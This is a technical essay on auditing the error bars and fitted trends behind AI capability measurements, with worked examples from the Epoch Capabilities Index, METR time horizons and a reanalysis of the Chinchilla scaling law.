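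Overfitting can also push R-squared above the ceiling. If the ceiling is 0.64, a curve with five parameters fitted to ten scores would have an expected R-squared of about 0.80, because the extra parameters fit the noise. Adjusted R-squared corrects for the number of parameters, so it is the better figure to compare with the ceiling.

Shared error also pushes R-squared above the ceiling, because it is part of the standard error but does not scatter the models around the curve. If 2.5 of the 3 points are shared, the independent part is √(3² − 2.5²) = 1.7 points and the correct ceiling is 0.89. The last possibility is that the reported standard error is too large.

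An understated standard error misleads in the other direction. If evaluators report a standard error of 1.5 points when the true value is 3, the ceiling on R² appears to be 0.91 when it is actually 0.64. An analyst whose curve is already perfect will then look for a better one that doesn't exist.

### R-squared over long periods

R-squared rises with the length of the period even if neither the trend nor the noise changes. The next table assumes steady progress of 14 points a year, independent noise of 2 points and models spread evenly over time.

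| Period | SD of the trend itself | Expected R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.0 points | 0.20 |
| 6 months | 2.0 points | 0.51 |
| 1 year | 4.0 points | 0.80 |
| 3 years | 12.1 points | 0.97 |

A high R-squared over three years therefore mostly reflects how much the models improved in that time. It is almost useless for detecting a recent change in the rate of progress. If progress slowed to 7 points a year for the last six months, the R-squared of a straight line would fall only from 0.974 to 0.969.

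The same effect inflates correlations between benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 between those from the same category, and cites these correlations as a reason to combine the benchmarks into a single index. But benchmarks that all rank 2026 models above 2023 models will correlate well even if a different 2026 model scores best on each. The correlations are therefore better evidence for using a single index to track long-run progress than for using one to compare models with similar scores.

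### What the Epoch Capabilities Index fits

Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model would score 50%. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise around that point. The fit used ordinary least squares with a small penalty on large parameter values, so every score had equal weight whatever its error bar. When a model had several results under different evaluation settings, the fit used only the highest, which favours models tested more often.

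Each error bar in the paper shows how far a model's capability can move before the fitting loss rises by 5%, which is not a confidence interval. With 1,324 scores and 253 free parameters, chi-squared should be about 1,071, and 5% of that is 54. If the errors were independent with equal variance and the other parameters stayed fixed, the bar would extend √54, or about seven, standard errors on each side. It would also widen as Epoch added scores for other models, because 5% of a larger loss is a larger amount. Ho and colleagues don't claim any level of coverage for these bars, and readers shouldn't assume one.

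Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the Bayesian fit that has since replaced this one. The new fit gives each benchmark its own noise level, σ, and assumes that a score with expected value p has a standard deviation of 2σ√(p(1 − p)). Epoch estimates σ from how far scores fall from the curve. This scatter includes run-to-run noise, differences in harness and the particular strengths of individual models. The fit doesn't use the error bars that developers publish, so understating them doesn't affect the index.

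Dividing a score's standard deviation by the steepness of the curve, αp(1 − p), converts it into index points. Suppose σ were 10 percentage points on both of these benchmarks, whose slopes Epoch publishes:

| Benchmark | Uncertainty from a score of 50% | Uncertainty from a score of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) | 1.9 index points | 4.4 index points |
| WeirdML (slope 0.08) | 5.0 index points | 11.5 index points |

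A nearly solved benchmark thus adds little information about a strong model. *A benchmark is a sensor* does a similar calculation for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A score of 50% implies an index value of 161.6 with an uncertainty of 0.75, and a score of 95% implies 176 with an uncertainty of 4. Constant noise would produce this fivefold increase in uncertainty. Under Epoch's assumption that noise shrinks near 100%, the increase would be only 2.3-fold.

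### What the index's intervals omit

Epoch reports 90% credible intervals, which an auditor should widen by about 19% before comparing them with 95% intervals. After fitting, Epoch rescales every draw from the posterior distribution so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, so those two models have no interval. Uncertainty about these two anchors passes into the other models' scores. If the true gap between the anchors were 21 points instead of 20, rescaling it to 20 would lower a score of 160 to 158.6 and a score of 170 to 168.1. Because strong models share this error, the intervals of two of them can overlap even when their order is fairly certain.

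The fit treats a model's scores as independent after accounting for capability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues' residuals cast doubt on this. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. A model that is unusually good at coding tends to beat its predictions on all coding benchmarks. If a model has eight equally informative scores whose residuals have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of its capability estimate is 1 + 7 × 0.3 = 3.1 times the value under independence, so the interval should be about 1.8 times as wide.

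The intervals also treat the choice of 41 benchmarks as fixed. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* compares Epoch's index with a version that Anthropic computes from its own benchmarks. His best guess is that they differ because Anthropic's contains more agentic and coding tasks, while mathematics drives more of Epoch's at the top end. A claim about general capability should allow for the choice of benchmarks, but a credible interval computed from one set does not.

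For narrower indexes, such as one for mathematics, Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a bootstrap that does resample each model's benchmark results. But a model needs only two benchmarks to be included. For a simple average of two results, the variance estimated by this resampling is on average half the true variance, which makes the standard error about 29% too small.

Some errors don't average out no matter how many benchmarks there are. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that developers may publish only flattering results or train towards particular benchmarks. Epoch's own test runs and independent leaderboards reduce the first problem but not the second.

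### Trends in the index

In September 2026, Epoch AI published two straight-line trends through the models that led the index when they came out. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, improved by 14 points a year, and earlier models by 6. Epoch used ordinary least squares. Weighted least squares would need modifying for these scores, because an anchor with a standard error of zero has infinite weight, so the line would have to pass through it.

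The published 90% intervals are enough to compute a noise ceiling for each trend, with each standard error estimated as the interval's width divided by 3.29.

| | Reasoning models | Non-reasoning models | Non-reasoning models without GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in the fit | 13 | 10 | 9 |
| SD of the scores | 7.6 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Typical SE (root mean square) | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
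| Adjusted R-squared of the line | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Slope, points a year | 14.2 | 6.4 | 10.8 |

The first two trends are slightly above their ceilings, which chance could easily explain. Without GPT-4, the remaining nine models fall within a point of a straight line, although their standard errors are typically about 2 points. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for this, even though GPT-4 was dropped after the data were seen. Much of the gap probably comes from errors shared through the anchors and the common benchmarks, and from the selection of models, because a model has to beat every earlier one to enter the fit and those with unlucky scores drop out. The intervals are therefore a poor guide to how much neighbouring models scatter independently.

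GPT-4 came out almost a year before the next model in its group, so it strongly influences the slope. Its 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, and lowering its score by one point would raise the slope by 0.44 points a year. Leaving it out raises the earlier pace from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year and reduces the acceleration from 2.2-fold to 1.3-fold. This is no reason to discard GPT-4, but the scores of the nine later models suggest that the pace had already picked up in 2024, before most of the reasoning models came out. A single slope for the whole earlier period cannot show that change.

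Epoch's 90% interval for each slope spans the slopes from 500 refits of the index. It covers uncertainty in the scores but not the scatter of models around the line, so it would have zero width if the scores were known exactly. The scatter alone gives the earlier slope a standard error of about 1.2 points a year. Epoch includes the scatter in its separate prediction band for the next leading model.

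Other tests for acceleration also don't use the error bars. Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend, which they placed in April 2024, and found that the slope was 1.95 times as steep afterwards. They would declare an acceleration if this ratio exceeded a threshold, set here at 2, however uncertain the two slopes were. On simulated data with no acceleration, the procedure raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and they recommend using it only to flag cases for further study. Anthropic also divides a late slope by an early one, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which takes a ratio above 1 as a sign of acceleration. With a straight trend and symmetric noise, the ratio exceeds 1 about half the time, so a ratio above 1 is weak evidence of acceleration without a standard error.

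A sounder approach is to test how well each curve predicts later models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve by unweighted least squares to the earlier part of each series, measured their errors on models released in the next six months, then added one observation to the fitted data and repeated this. On three of four measures, including the index, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. On the fourth, based on WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, but that measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch also dropped one observation at a time to see whether the best curve changed. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, and Epoch concludes that it can't determine a precise growth rate.

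This is good evidence of an acceleration on the index, and understated error bars could not have produced it by inflating chi-squared. The size of the acceleration is much less certain. Another Epoch AI analysis, which extends the index back to December 2021 and splits it in April 2024, finds that the pace rose from about 8 to 15 points a year, but Epoch warns that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain. The later pace is 14 or 15 points a year in both of Epoch's analyses, while estimates of the earlier pace range from 6 to almost 11, depending on which models the fit includes. A claim that the pace has doubled therefore depends mainly on a few of the oldest and least certain scores.

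## Checking error bars against residuals

Residuals can show that error bars are much too narrow, but not that they are correct. The test compares the scatter of the scores around a fitted curve with the scatter their error bars imply. If the scores scatter far more than that, either the error bars or the curve must be wrong. If the two agree, the error bars may still be wrong, because two mistakes may have offset each other or all the scores may share an error that doesn't appear as scatter.

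### How the test works

When the curve is the true one and the errors are independent and normal, each standardized residual is a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In *Dos and don'ts of reduced chi-squared*, a paper for astronomers, Andrae, Schulze-Hartung and Melchior (2010) derive from this that the sum of the squared residuals has a mean equal to the degrees of freedom and a variance of twice that. Reduced chi-squared therefore has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √(2/degrees of freedom).

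A fitted curve lies closer to the data than the true curve does. Gezerlis and Williams (2022), in *Six textbook mistakes in data analysis*, generated 50 points from a known curve and found that the fitted parameters made the data more probable than the true parameters did. With N scores and P fitted parameters, the standardized residuals of a linear fit have an average variance of (N − P)/N instead of 1, so analysts divide chi-squared by N − P rather than N.

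Reduced chi-squared varies widely by chance in small fits. With ten degrees of freedom, a chi-squared of 15 or more occurs by chance 13% of the time, and one of 20 or more occurs 3% of the time, according to *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019). A reduced chi-squared of 1.5 is therefore unremarkable in such a fit, but one of 2 is suspicious.

The next table gives the chance that a test at the 5% level detects understated error bars when the curve is right and the errors are independent.

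| Degrees of freedom | Standard deviation of reduced chi-squared | True SE 1.2 times the reported one | 1.5 times | 2 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 16% | 38% | 67% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.45 | 24% | 62% | 92% | over 99% |
| 18 | 0.33 | 33% | 80% | 99% | over 99% |

An outsider can check error bars against residuals using only the published scores, their error bars and whatever the curve is fitted against, such as release dates. With 20 scores and a straight line, the test almost always catches error bars that are half the correct size, and errors that large have occurred in real benchmarks. Unusually small residuals are informative too. For example, the nine non-reasoning models left in Epoch AI's trend after GPT-4 is dropped have a reduced chi-squared below 0.1.

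### Six time horizons from METR

In January 2026, METR (2026) published new time horizons for models on an enlarged set of tasks. This section uses six of them as an example. They are not METR's current values, because METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026.

Horizons grow roughly exponentially, so the analyst uses weighted least squares to fit a straight line to their logarithms as a function of release date. The standard error of each logarithm is ln(high/low)/3.92, where high and low are the ends of the 95% interval. For GPT-5 this is ln(480/117)/3.92 = 0.36, so one standard error corresponds to a factor of about 1.4 in the horizon.

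| Model | Release date | Horizon in minutes (95% interval) | SE of the logarithm | Value on the line, minutes | Standardized residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | 0.37 | 3.2 | +0.23 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 60 (32–106) | 0.31 | 82 | −1.01 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 121 (74–201) | 0.25 | 103 | +0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 101 (58–170) | 0.27 | 121 | −0.66 |
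| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 214 (117–480) | 0.36 | 172 | +0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 320 (170–729) | 0.37 | 282 | +0.34 |

The line doubles every 153 days. The squared residuals add up to 2.40, and six points minus two parameters leave four degrees of freedom, so reduced chi-squared is 0.60. That is well within the expected 1 ± 0.71. Changing all the error bars by the same factor changes only the statistic:

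| Error bars | Chi-squared | Reduced chi-squared | Chance of a value this high or higher | Chance of a value this low or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 9.6 | 2.40 | 4.8% | 95% |
| As published | 2.4 | 0.60 | 66% | 34% |
| Doubled | 0.6 | 0.15 | 96% | 3.7% |

The test gives only weak evidence against error bars half or twice the published size. At the 95% level, the six points are compatible with true independent errors from 0.46 to 2.2 times the published ones.

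The chi-squared of 2.40 is even weaker evidence about GPT-4's own error bar. GPT-4 came out almost two years before the other five models, so it largely determines the left end of the line, which has to pass close to its score. Even if every assumption held, GPT-4's standardized residual would have a standard deviation of only 0.28. Shrinking its error bar to almost nothing would raise chi-squared only to 2.46. An auditor worried about a particular score should therefore check how strongly that score influences the fit before being reassured by a small residual.

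The verdict also depends on which models are in the fit. METR's table includes a later version of GPT-4, released on 6 November 2023, with a horizon of 3.6 minutes (1.6–7.5), whereas the six-model line predicts 9.4 minutes. Adding this model raises chi-squared to 6.6 on five degrees of freedom, which is still ordinary (p = 0.25). With halved error bars, though, adding it lowers the p-value from 0.048 to about 0.0001. The large residual could arise because the halved error bars are too small, or because progress was slow in 2023 and faster afterwards, in which case a straight line is the wrong curve.

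### One statistic, several unknowns

That ambiguity is general. Suppose the true standard error is c times the reported one, a share ρ of the error variance is common to all the scores, and the best-fitting curve typically misses the true trend by m. With equal error bars and many scores, reduced chi-squared should be roughly:

c²(1 − ρ) + (m/reported SE)²

An auditor sees only the total, and different combinations of faults give the same one.

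| Error bars | Share of variance in common | Curve's typical miss | Expected reduced chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Half the correct size | 75% | 0 | 1 |
| Twice the correct size | 0 | 0.87 reported SEs | 1 |
| Half the correct size | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Correct | 0 | 1.73 reported SEs | 4 |

Columbia University's *Chi-squared per degree of freedom*, a guide for physics students, lists similar possible causes. A ratio far above 1 can come from a function of the wrong form, error bars that omit a source of error, a calculation mistake or a fitting program that got stuck in a local minimum. A ratio far below 1 can come from too many free parameters, error bars that are too large or a failure to account for correlations between the errors.

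Andrae and colleagues reanalysed another team's disputed claim that a nearby star has six planets instead of four. The claim rested partly on reduced chi-squared, which fell from 8.4 with one planet to 3.5 with four and 2.5 with six. Someone who trusted the six-planet fit would have concluded that the error bars were too small by a factor of √2.5, or about 1.6. Andrae and colleagues instead compared the whole distribution of standardized residuals from the four- and six-planet fits with a standard normal distribution. Neither fit matched it, but the four-planet fit came closer. They think the mismatch most likely arose because the other team assumed circular orbits, when the real ones may be elliptical.

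Plotting the residuals in order can help separate the two explanations. If the error bars are too small but the curve is right, positive and negative residuals should fall in random order. If the curve has the wrong shape, neighbouring residuals tend to have the same sign. Ten positive and ten negative residuals in random order form 11 unbroken stretches of one sign on average, with a standard deviation of 2.2. A straight line fitted to a strongly curved trend produces about three stretches. This check is weak with only six points, and it can't detect a curve that is wrong in an irregular way.

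An analyst who distrusts the error bars can also treat them as unknown and estimate them together with the curve. *Data analysis recipes* (2010) describes a Bayesian version that starts with a prior for the size of the errors, and notes that the results will be reasonable if the model is reasonable. This condition limits the method, because the estimated errors will include any error in the curve itself.

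### Errors that all the scores share

METR's six models attempted the same tasks, so an unusually easy set would raise the whole line and leave the residuals almost unchanged. METR computes each model's interval separately by resampling task families, then tasks, then attempts, according to its March post on modelling assumptions (METR, 2026). Each interval therefore includes uncertainty from the choice of tasks, much of which is common to all the models. Accordingly, METR says in its note on the measure's limitations that the error bars for comparisons between models are a bit smaller.

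Shared tasks bias chi-squared downwards. If half of the error variance were common to the six models, chi-squared would average about 2 instead of 4. Allowing for this would lower the p-value for the halved error bars from 0.048 to 0.0007 and move the statistic for the doubled error bars from the lowest 3.7% of its expected distribution to the lowest 12%. The ordinary test therefore rejects narrow error bars too rarely and wide ones too often, and the observed chi-squared of 0.60 per degree of freedom is not a sign that METR's intervals are too wide.

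A straight line can also absorb a shared error that grows steadily with release date, since it only has to tilt. METR's change of tasks shows this. In moving from 170 tasks to 228, METR lowered its estimate for the original GPT-4 by 35% and raised those for the five newer models by 7% to 55%. Fitting the same six models with the old values and intervals gives this comparison:

| Task set | Doubling time of the line | Chi-squared on 4 degrees of freedom |
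|---|---|---|
| Old, 170 tasks | 189 days | 1.3 |
| New, 228 tasks | 153 days | 2.4 |

Both fits pass the test easily, although their estimates of the pace of progress differ by almost a quarter. METR's fits to models since 2023 changed by a similar amount, from 165 to 131 days, and METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The mistake METR corrected in March also changed the slope, because it tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones.

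Some correlations can inflate chi-squared instead. An error common to every score mostly vanishes from the residuals, but if only a few models share an error because the same company built them or the same harness ran them, their scores can lie together on one side of the curve and make the curve look wrong. *A practical guide to Basic Statistical Techniques for Data Analysis in Cosmology* (2007) lists ignored correlations among the reasons that a correct model can appear to fit badly.

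### Flexible curves and rescaled error bars

Each added parameter lets the curve follow some of the noise. In a linear fit, subtracting the number of independent parameters from the number of data points corrects for this exactly on average. "Linear" means linear in the parameters, so a parabola and a straight line fitted to logarithms both qualify.

Nonlinear fits have no such rule. Andrae and colleagues give the example of A cos(Bx + C), which has only three parameters but can pass through any number of points at different positions if B is large enough. Chi-squared is therefore always zero, and the fit has no degrees of freedom. The flexibility of other nonlinear curves can change with their parameters. The degrees of freedom can lie anywhere between 0 and N − 1, and Andrae and colleagues conclude that nobody should use reduced chi-squared for nonlinear models.

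Andrae and colleagues' argument is right, but their ban is stricter than most audits need. The S-shaped curves in AI evaluation are much less flexible than a wave of unlimited frequency, and N − P is often a fair approximation of the degrees of freedom when the data determine every parameter well. They object that an analyst can't know in advance how good the approximation is. That is true of the 1,071 degrees of freedom that N − P gives for the original Epoch Capabilities Index.

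With simulation, the auditor doesn't have to count degrees of freedom. *A practical guide to Basic Statistical Techniques for Data Analysis in Cosmology* recommends generating artificial datasets with the known error distribution and putting each through the same fitting procedure. The auditor can generate a thousand such datasets from the fitted curve and the reported error bars, refit the curve to each, and compare the observed chi-squared with the thousand simulated values. The simulation can also include a guess at the shared error, to see how much that would change the result.

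The test is useless if the analyst has already used the residuals to set the error bars. *Error estimation in astronomy* (2010) criticises a published analysis whose authors rescaled their measurement errors until reduced chi-squared was exactly 1. Such rescaling assumes normal errors, a linear model and, most importantly, a correct curve. It also guarantees a perfect result for any later test on the same residuals. In the six-model example, rescaling would make METR's error bars 23% narrower because of a low reduced chi-squared that chance and shared tasks could easily explain.

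Epoch AI's current fit estimates each benchmark's noise from how far its scores fall from the curve, so the typical residual will match the estimated noise even if the curve fits poorly. Before computing chi-squared, an auditor must find out whether the error bars came from repeated measurement, a formula based on the items, or the residuals.

### Single pass/fail results

Many fits in AI evaluation use individual passes and failures instead of average scores. METR's horizons, for example, come from logistic curves that relate a model's success to task length. Analysts often judge a logistic fit by its deviance, which measures how improbable the results are under the fitted curve. For results y of 0 or 1 and fitted probabilities p, it is

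D = −2 Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

In an ordinary regression, dividing the deviance by the degrees of freedom gives a rough counterpart of reduced chi-squared. But with one attempt per item it says almost nothing about fit. Maximum-likelihood fitting makes the sum of y × ln(p/(1 − p)) equal to the sum of p × ln(p/(1 − p)). Substituting one for the other removes the observed results from the formula:

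D = −2 Σ [p ln(p/(1 − p)) + ln(1 − p)]

Tygert and Ward (2013) point out in *Testing goodness-of-fit for logistic regression* that the deviance depends only on the fitted probabilities, so the results affect it only through those probabilities.

In an extreme case, a model passes 140 of 200 tasks and the analyst fits the same probability, 70%, to all of them. The deviance is 244, or 1.23 per degree of freedom, whether the 60 failures are scattered at random or fall on the 60 longest tasks, even though the fit would be very poor in the second case. With this kind of fit, the deviance per task depends only on the pass rate, and would be 0.40 at a pass rate of 95% and 1.39 at 50%.

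Chi-squared fails in the same way, because the sum of (y − p)²/(p(1 − p)) over the 200 tasks is exactly 200 whatever the order of the failures.

Tygert and Ward fitted a constant probability to a classic medical dataset with 39 pass/fail outcomes, ignoring its two explanatory variables. The deviance gave a p-value of 0.25 and chi-squared gave 0.39, so neither detected a problem. They then sorted the outcomes by the predictions of a regression that used both variables, added up the residuals in that order and looked for the largest running total. This test detected the problem, with a p-value of 0.0000003, because the ordering used the variables that the constant fit had ignored.

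Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026), in *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers*, compared about 25 tests with 10,000 simulations for each scenario. Several classical tests rejected correct models far too often, and others rarely detected wrong ones. The popular Hosmer–Lemeshow test sorts outcomes into ten groups by predicted probability and compares the expected and observed number of successes in each. It was less powerful than the five tests Ebrahim and El-Kotory recommend. Even good tests can miss a flawed model. In a study of low birth weight, a regression that omitted interactions between the variables passed nearly all of the tests. Ebrahim and El-Kotory therefore advise also plotting predicted against observed success rates. For a time horizon, an auditor can compare the fitted curve with the actual success rate in each band of task lengths.

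### Repeating the measurement

Replicate runs measure noise without relying on a fitted curve, so an auditor can use them to tell whether excess scatter comes from understated error bars or from another source. Suppose 20 scores have reported standard errors of 3 points but scatter around the fitted curve with a standard deviation of 6, so reduced chi-squared is 4. If repeat runs of the same model also have a standard deviation of 6 points, the error bars are too small. If the repeats have a standard deviation of only 3, the error bars are right for reruns, and the remaining scatter of √(6² − 3²) = 5.2 points comes from a poorly fitting curve or from items that suit some models better than others.

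METR has published a small set of replicates. It ran five models on its old tasks under two software frameworks, Vivaria and Inspect:

| Model | Horizon under Vivaria, minutes | Horizon under Inspect, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

From these pairs, the standard deviation of one estimate around its rerun value is 0.18 on the logarithmic scale, or about 19%. The typical published standard error is 0.44, or about 55%. So only about a sixth of the reported variance appears when METR repeats the evaluation on the same tasks. The share from reruns may be even smaller, because the differences within pairs also include any effect of the framework. Five pairs give a very rough estimate, with a 95% range for the standard deviation from 0.11 to 0.43. But the result makes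 sense, because METR's intervals also cover the choice of tasks, and METR says they overstate the variance between runs.

Replicates on fixed tasks can't test the part of the interval that covers task selection. If METR had underestimated that part by half, these five pairs would look the same. But when METR compared scores task by task, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, a difference readers could miss if they looked only at each model's two intervals, which overlap considerably.

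Repeated attempts at each item also make chi-squared informative again for pass/fail data. With K attempts per item, the auditor compares the number of successes S with the expected Kp and averages (S − Kp)²/(Kp(1 − p)) over the items. The average should be near 1 if attempts are independent and the curve gives the right probability for every item. If true success rates vary around the curve, the average will be about 1 + (K − 1)ρ, where ρ is now the correlation between attempts at the same item. With one attempt, this expression is 1 for any ρ, so the auditor can't detect this kind of overdispersion from single results.

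METR typically makes eight attempts per task, and one of the alternatives it tried in the March post was a beta-binomial curve with a correlation of 0.1. That correlation would give an average of 1.7, so a standard error that treated the attempts as independent would be too small by a factor of √1.7, or 1.3. With the correlation of 0.76 from the made-up benchmark of mostly all-or-nothing items, the average would be 6.3 and the factor 2.5. METR avoids this mistake in its published intervals by using a bootstrap that resamples whole tasks and families before it resamples attempts. The check doesn't show whether the success rates vary because the tasks differ in ways other than length or because the curve has the wrong shape, but either one invalidates an error bar that assumes independence.

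### New items and simulated results

If the choice of items causes an error that affects all the models, evaluators can detect it only by testing on new items. Suppose ten models average 70% on the made-up benchmark of 200 items, and evaluators then test them on 100 new items from the same source. For one model, the change in score has a standard error of 5.6 points if the error bars cover the choice of items, but only 2.7 points if they cover reruns alone. If all ten models lose about 8 points, the residuals around a trend line will be nearly the same on both sets. The loss is 1.4 times the larger standard error, which is not unusual, but 2.9 times the smaller one, so rerun-only intervals don't support claims about new items.

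The same new items caused all ten losses, so the losses aren't ten independent confirmations. Estimating the size of the shared error would take several new sets of items. The evaluators also need to rule out other causes, such as models having seen the old items in training or the new ones being harder by design. Setting aside existing items takes less work, and METR sets aside whole task families to compare alternative curves. But randomly splitting one benchmark in half many times only recovers the variance between its items, which the standard formula already uses. If the items are clustered, the auditor should hold out whole groups, since a passage with questions in both halves makes the halves more alike than two separate benchmarks would be.

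A posterior predictive check tests whether the complete statistical model, including its noise, could have produced data like those observed. It uses the posterior predictive distribution, which Gezerlis and Williams define as the model's predictions averaged over the posterior distribution of its parameters. The auditor draws a set of parameters from the posterior, uses them to simulate a complete set of results, and computes a feature of those results. After repeating this many times, the auditor sees where the observed feature falls among the simulated ones.

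The feature compared between the real and simulated data must be one that the fit did not already match. Agreement between runs is a better choice than the average score, which almost any fitted model will reproduce. If an analyst treats five runs of 200 items as 1,000 independent results with a 70% pass rate, all five runs should agree on 0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵ = 17% of the items, or about 34, with a standard deviation of about 5. On the mostly all-or-nothing benchmark, they agree on about 162. The simulated data never come close to this, so the auditor knows that the pooled error bar wrongly assumes the results are independent.

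These checks work for nonlinear models and small samples, but they are somewhat too easy to pass because they use the same data to fit and test the model. They also can't detect errors that don't show up in the observed results. For example, if a judge scores every model 3 points too high, the data behind the simulation will contain the same bias, so comparing simulated and observed results won't reveal it.

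The table assumes that the evaluators used the same prompts, judge and harness throughout, so none of the checks covers uncertainty from those choices.

| Check | What the auditor needs | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced chi-squared | Published scores, error bars and the curve | Independent errors far larger than the error bars | Shared errors; whether the curve or the error bars are at fault; an error bar on a point that fixes the curve |
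| Order of the residuals | The same, with perhaps 20 scores or more | A curve with the wrong overall shape | Understated error bars around a correct curve |
| Deviance with one pass/fail result per item | Item results and fitted probabilities | Almost nothing | A wrong curve; differences between items |
| Replicate runs | At least two full runs per model | Understated variation between runs | Understated variation from the choice of items |
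| Overdispersion across attempts | Several attempts per item | Error bars that wrongly treat attempts as independent | Whether item differences or a wrong curve caused the excess; shared errors |
| New items | A separate set from the same source | Error from the choice of items, including error shared by all models | The size of the shared error, from one new set alone; whether a change comes from chance or from prior exposure |
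| Posterior predictive checks | The full statistical model and the data | False assumptions about noise, independence or shape, if the chosen feature responds to them | Shared errors; faults that do not affect the chosen feature |

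## Audits of two published fits: Chinchilla and METR's time horizon

Researchers have publicly reanalysed two of the most influential fits in AI, the 2022 Chinchilla scaling law and METR's time horizon. The Chinchilla law has guided how much text developers use to train a model of a given size. It predicts training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rather than a benchmark score. It is still relevant here because outsiders used methods that work for any fitted curve to show that its published interval was wrong.

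### The Chinchilla fit and its residuals

Hoffmann and colleagues, who proposed the law, trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. In one of their analyses they fitted the final loss L with a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens (pieces of words) in its training text. The fit supplies the other five numbers. Training compute, C, is roughly proportional to N × D. For a given amount of compute, the model size with the lowest loss is proportional to C^a, where

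a = β/(α + β)

If a is 0.5, developers should increase model size and training data at the same rate. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval for a from 0.454 to 0.455.

The Chinchilla team released no table of losses, so Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, rebuilt the data from a figure in the original paper. The position of each point gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs but left five out of their main fit because those models had very little training text for their size and unusually high losses.

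The published curve fitted the other 240 runs badly. Its residuals were not centred on zero, and a new fit of the same formula came closer to the data for 90% of the runs. Much of the misfit came from rounding. The paper prints β as 0.28, while comments in its source file give 0.2849. For a run with 10¹¹ tokens, using the rounded value raises the term B/D^β by (10¹¹)^0.0049 − 1, or 13%, and the predicted loss by about 0.04.

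| Parameters | Log-likelihood on the 240 runs |
|---|---|
| As printed | 562 |
| Before rounding | 838 |
| New fit | 880 |

Undoing the rounding removes 276 of the 318 points separating the printed parameters from the new fit. The residual plots then look very similar, but the remaining 42 points still give a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁶. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the noise from the residuals, so an understated error bar can't have inflated this difference.

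### An interval that would need 600,000 training runs

The residuals showed that the parameters were wrong. To show that the reported interval for a was also too narrow, Besiroglu and colleagues compared its width with the number of runs. Their bootstrap gave a standard error of 0.018 for a, so an 80% interval is 2 × 1.28 × 0.018 = 0.046 wide, while the reported interval was 0.001 wide.

Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs. Besiroglu and colleagues rounded the ratio of the widths to 50 and concluded that an interval this narrow would take about 50² × 240 = 600,000 runs. Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500. The unrounded ratio of 46 gives about 508,000 runs, and if the original interval was really 0.002 wide but rounding hid this, it would still take about 127,000.

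Readers could have spotted a problem from the published intervals alone. The paper also gives an interval of 0.542 to 0.543 for b, the corresponding exponent for the amount of data. Since b equals 1 − a, the interval for a implies an interval of 0.545 to 0.546 for b, which doesn't overlap with the published one.

The width matters because people use the law to plan much larger models. The best ratio of tokens to parameters is proportional to *C*^(1 − 2*a*). With 1,000 times as much compute, an uncertainty of ±0.0005 in *a* changes the predicted ratio by up to 0.7%, while ±0.023 changes it by up to 37%. The original fit also recommended about 70 tokens per parameter. The new fit gives about 20, in line with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two analyses and the ratio they used to train Chinchilla.

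One of the original paper's lead authors acknowledged the mistake. The fitting program averaged the errors of all the runs when it should have added them up. This made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller, so the program met its stopping rule before it found the best fit. The bootstrap refits also stopped early, close to their starting points, so the resulting interval was too narrow to reflect the uncertainty in a.

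Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, repeated the reanalysis with software that reads coordinates directly from a PDF. They decoded 115 runs and estimated that a is about 0.50, with an interval about 0.045 wide, so careless tracing of the figure does not explain the wider interval. But both reanalyses use runs from the same laboratory, so their agreement confirms the calculation more than the value of a.

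Sun and Xiao also reproduced the narrow interval by starting each bootstrap refit from the full-data solution instead of refitting independently. This shortcut should be harmless if the program runs until it finds the best fit for each resample. Besiroglu and colleagues also skipped the broad search for starting points in their bootstrap, but their interval was still wide. So the narrow interval probably requires both starting from the full-data solution and a program that stops too soon. An auditor can test for this by refitting a few resamples from distant starting points and checking whether the answers agree.

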